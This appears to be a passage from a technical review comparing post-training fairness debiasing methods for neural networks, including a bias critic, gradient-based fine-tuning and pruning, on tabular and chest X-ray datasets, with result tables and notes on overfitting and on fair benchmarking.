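Marcinkevičs and colleagues tested the critic with Savani and colleagues' own code. They repeated the procedure for 20 different splits of each dataset into training, validation and test data. Besides Adult, Bank and COMPAS, they used MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records, to predict deaths in hospital.

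The experiments compared the critic with bias gradient descent/ascent, which follows the average-score formula, and with a pruning method introduced in the same paper. Pruning computes how strongly each unit in the network affects the value of the same formula, switches off the most influential units a few at a time, and returns the least biased network whose balanced accuracy is above a chosen minimum. The attribute adversary trained a new network on the full training data, while the fine-tuning methods used only the validation data.

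Each cell below gives the average SPD on test data, followed by balanced accuracy.

| Method | Adult, sex | Bank, age | COMPAS, race | MIMIC-III, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | −0.32 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.19 / 0.65 | −0.19 / 0.75 |
| Random perturbation | −0.04 / 0.60 | 0.03 / 0.60 | 0.09 / 0.60 | −0.04 / 0.67 |
| Bias critic | −0.03 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.61 | 0.03 / 0.56 | −0.03 / 0.64 |
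| Average-score formula | −0.01 / 0.66 | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.04 / 0.64 | −0.01 / 0.73 |
| Pruning | −0.04 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.84 | 0.02 / 0.63 | 0.00 / 0.69 |
| Attribute adversary | −0.02 / 0.55 | 0.06 / 0.69 | 0.05 / 0.60 | −0.02 / 0.71 |
| Reject option | −0.04 / 0.79 | 0.08 / 0.66 | −0.01 / 0.50 | −0.05 / 0.68 |
| Equalised odds | −0.09 / 0.73 | 0.06 / 0.70 | 0.03 / 0.60 | −0.01 / 0.57 |

The critic reduced SPD but greatly lowered balanced accuracy. On Adult, it cut SPD from −0.32 to −0.03, while balanced accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.56, only 0.06 above a classifier that gives everyone the same decision. On Bank, the formula reached a similar SPD with no measurable loss of balanced accuracy, while the critic lost 0.25.

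The pattern holds across all 16 comparisons in the study, which include the other MIMIC-III groups, the EOD results and the chest X-rays. The formula had higher balanced accuracy than the critic in all 16 and lower average bias in 15. The critic had higher balanced accuracy than random perturbation in only two and lower average bias in five. Many of these differences are small, but they are not evidence that the critic's gradient works better than random search.

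The formula's averages make it look somewhat better than it is. Its SPD on Adult averaged −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.04 between splits, so positive and negative results partly cancel. If the values follow a bell curve, their typical size is about 0.03, the same as the critic's, and almost a quarter of the networks would fall outside the 0.05 limit. The critic's results varied by less than 0.005. A developer who had to stay within the limit every time might prefer the critic for that consistency, although reject option classification was nearly as consistent on Adult, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79.

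The critic did worse on equal opportunity. Its average EOD remained above 0.05 in four of the six tabular tasks, including COMPAS, where it fell from 0.20 to 0.14. With the formula, average EOD exceeded 0.05 only on COMPAS, where it was 0.06.

Adult was difficult for the formula too, and Marcinkevičs and colleagues suspected that the size of the initial bias was the cause. To test this, they generated artificial data in which they could vary the bias while the original network's balanced accuracy stayed at 0.87. After fine-tuning with the formula, balanced accuracy was still 0.87 when the initial SPD was −0.03, but it fell to 0.74 for an initial SPD of −0.23 and to 0.57 for −0.49.

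Part of this loss is unavoidable without knowing people's groups, because equal approval rates require some wrong decisions when the groups' true outcomes differ. On the same data, fine-tuning for EOD kept balanced accuracy at 0.83 or higher but left an EOD of up to −0.09. For a very biased network, Marcinkevičs and colleagues recommend training a new one or using post-processing. They did not run the critic on these data.

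### Chest X-rays and memorised labels

The X-ray experiments used large image networks that others had already trained, which is the closest match to the setting for which Savani and colleagues recommend the critic. In one task the network had to detect pneumonia, and the two groups were white patients and Hispanic or Latino patients. In another it had to detect an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central chest, and the groups were men and women. The table gives average EOD and balanced accuracy on test images for VGG-16, one of the two networks used.

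| Method | Pneumonia, ethnicity | Enlarged cardiomediastinum, sex |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | −0.14 / 0.73 | −0.05 / 0.77 |
| Random perturbation | −0.11 / 0.71 | −0.03 / 0.75 |
| Bias critic | −0.13 / 0.70 | −0.04 / 0.73 |
| Average-score formula | −0.08 / 0.71 | −0.01 / 0.76 |
| Pruning | −0.09 / 0.71 | 0.00 / 0.76 |
| Attribute adversary | −0.13 / 0.71 | 0.00 / 0.75 |
| Reject option | −0.07 / 0.65 | −0.05 / 0.75 |
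| Equalised odds | 0.00 / 0.70 | 0.01 / 0.75 |

The critic barely changed the bias in either task. Results with ResNet-18 were similar, and random perturbation ended with a lower average EOD than the critic in all four X-ray tests. We would expect the opposite if the critic's advantage grew with the complexity of the data.

Marcinkevičs and colleagues suspected that the critic had overfitted, and their appendix confirms that something did:

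| Critic-based fine-tuning | Balanced accuracy: validation → test | EOD: validation → test |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, VGG-16 | 0.93 → 0.70 | −0.06 → −0.13 |
| Pneumonia, ResNet-18 | 1.00 → 0.71 | 0.00 → −0.14 |
| Cardiomediastinum, VGG-16 | 0.97 → 0.73 | −0.01 → −0.04 |
| Cardiomediastinum, ResNet-18 | 0.99 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.04 |

These figures suggest that the cause was the classifier rather than the critic. A balanced accuracy of 1.00 on the validation images means that the classifier had learned the correct answer for every one, so its EOD on them was zero. The critic would then learn to predict that there was no bias to remove.

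The fairness penalty may also have been weak. For their tabular tests, Marcinkevičs and colleagues took λ = 0.75 from the original work. If the X-ray runs used the same value in the published loss, a predicted bias of 0.14 would multiply the cross-entropy by only 1.08. The classifier would then be trained almost as usual, on a few thousand images or fewer. Fine-tuning with the average-score formula has no cross-entropy term, so it does not push the classifier to memorise labels. Its balanced accuracy was nearly the same on validation and test images.

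Here too, fine-tuning without a critic would distinguish between the two explanations, but the study does not include it. If memorisation is the cause, a smaller critic would not help, but stopping earlier or holding back some validation images might. Marcinkevičs and colleagues varied the number of epochs, the number of training steps and λ, without improvement.

One of the conference reviewers asked how large the validation set must be, since a developer with plenty of data could instead train a fair network from scratch. The validation sets, with 930 images for the pneumonia task and 3,368 for the other, were both too small to prevent memorisation.

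### Comparisons by other researchers

Zhang, Bao and colleagues also include the bias critic among their baselines. Their image test uses CIFAR-10S, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, with colour as an artificial protected attribute. For some kinds of object, 95% of the training pictures are in colour, and for the others 95% are grey, so a biased network uses colour as a clue to the object.

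| Method | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.892 | 0.080 |
| Attribute adversary | 0.841 | 0.099 |
| Layer-wise optimisation | 0.898 | 0.043 |
| Random perturbation | 0.913 | 0.048 |
| Bias critic | 0.917 | 0.051 |

The critic and random perturbation are practically tied on accuracy, since they differ by 0.004 and each varies by about 0.02 between runs. The paper's own method reached an accuracy of 0.935 with a bias of 0.014.

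On tabular data, the results depend on the dataset. Random perturbation scored higher than the critic on Adult for all three combinations of measure and group, for example 0.73 against 0.61 for average odds difference between the sexes. On COMPAS and Bank, random perturbation left average biases of 0.084 and 0.113, well above the limit, while the critic left biases of 0.036 and 0.050, with scores of 0.59 and 0.53. The COMPAS and Bank results are the most favourable independent results for the critic, although a score of 0.53 on Bank is close to useless.

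Random perturbation may also have trouble with larger models. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) compares ways of debiasing language models after training. Most of the methods reduced AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, by no more than 3.5%, but random perturbation reduced it by more. This result is not evidence that the critic works better on large models.

Larger benchmarks cover smooth penalties and adversaries but leave out the critic. The largest, *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), reports 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, covering smooth gap formulas, penalties on statistical dependence, and adversaries that predict the protected attribute. HSIC, a dependence penalty that few earlier papers had used as a baseline, gave the best trade-off between fairness and prediction quality. For most methods, developers could control the trade-off through the penalty's weight.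 Adversarial debiasing was the exception, which fits the training difficulties described earlier.

More recent comparisons focus on other methods. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) benchmarks in-processing methods for neural networks on tabular and image data, mainly penalties added to the loss. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) examines whether language models can replace traditional methods on tabular data. In 72.2% of comparisons, fine-tuning the language models gave significantly fairer results than showing them examples. Pre-processing the training data helped further.

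*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) includes a method that puts the fairness measure into the loss and fine-tunes only the last layer. This method might complement a critic, because the last layer receives no gradient from the critic in Savani and colleagues' pseudocode.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

The methods often optimize for different things. The critic's program maximizes balanced accuracy with bias under 0.05, whereas bias gradient descent/ascent minimizes bias with balanced accuracy above a floor. On Adult, that floor was 0.62 for SPD, so the latter could not have returned a network as inaccurate as the critic's unless the network lost accuracy on new data. A fairer comparison would give every method the same bias limit or trace each method's full trade-off between bias and accuracy.

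The tuning was also unequal. Marcinkevičs and colleagues set the floor for their own methods separately for each dataset and measure, but on tabular data they ran the critic with the settings from the original work, including 201 critic steps followed by 101 classifier steps. Taking 201 critic steps averages out much of the minibatch noise, but errors in the critic's predictions can still grow considerably over 101 classifier steps in a row. Other settings might have improved the critic's results. Savani and colleagues equalised running time instead, which favours methods that need little tuning.

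Reject option classification and equalised odds, both post-processing methods, require each person's group at the time of decision. This gives them an advantage, but a lender or hospital may not be able to supply that information. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that this advantage explains why only equalised odds removed the pneumonia gap. Ethnicity is harder to detect from an X-ray than sex, and a network that cannot distinguish the groups has difficulty treating them differently enough to close a gap. In Savani and colleagues' tabular tests, by contrast, the protected attribute was one of the network's inputs, so the critic-trained classifier also had it at decision time. Even with access to the protected attribute, reject option classification left half of the pneumonia gap in place.

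The threshold can change how much bias a method has to remove. For similar networks on Adult, the average SPD between the sexes before debiasing was −0.20 in Savani and colleagues' seed experiment and −0.32 in Marcinkevičs and colleagues' study, probably because the second team chose the threshold for balanced accuracy. Only a quarter of the people in Adult have a high income, so that threshold is usually below 0.5, which produces more positive decisions and a wider gap.

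Papers also prepare the data differently. Han and colleagues found that reported accuracies on Adult differ by as much as 0.17 between papers, more than the gap between most debiasing methods. On some datasets, the parity gap also varies widely between runs even without debiasing. Over ten runs with ordinary training, the gap on Bank averaged 10.9 percentage points with a standard deviation of 4.3, compared with 16.7 and 0.7 for sex on Adult. A ranking of methods on Bank from five seeds could therefore change with five different seeds.
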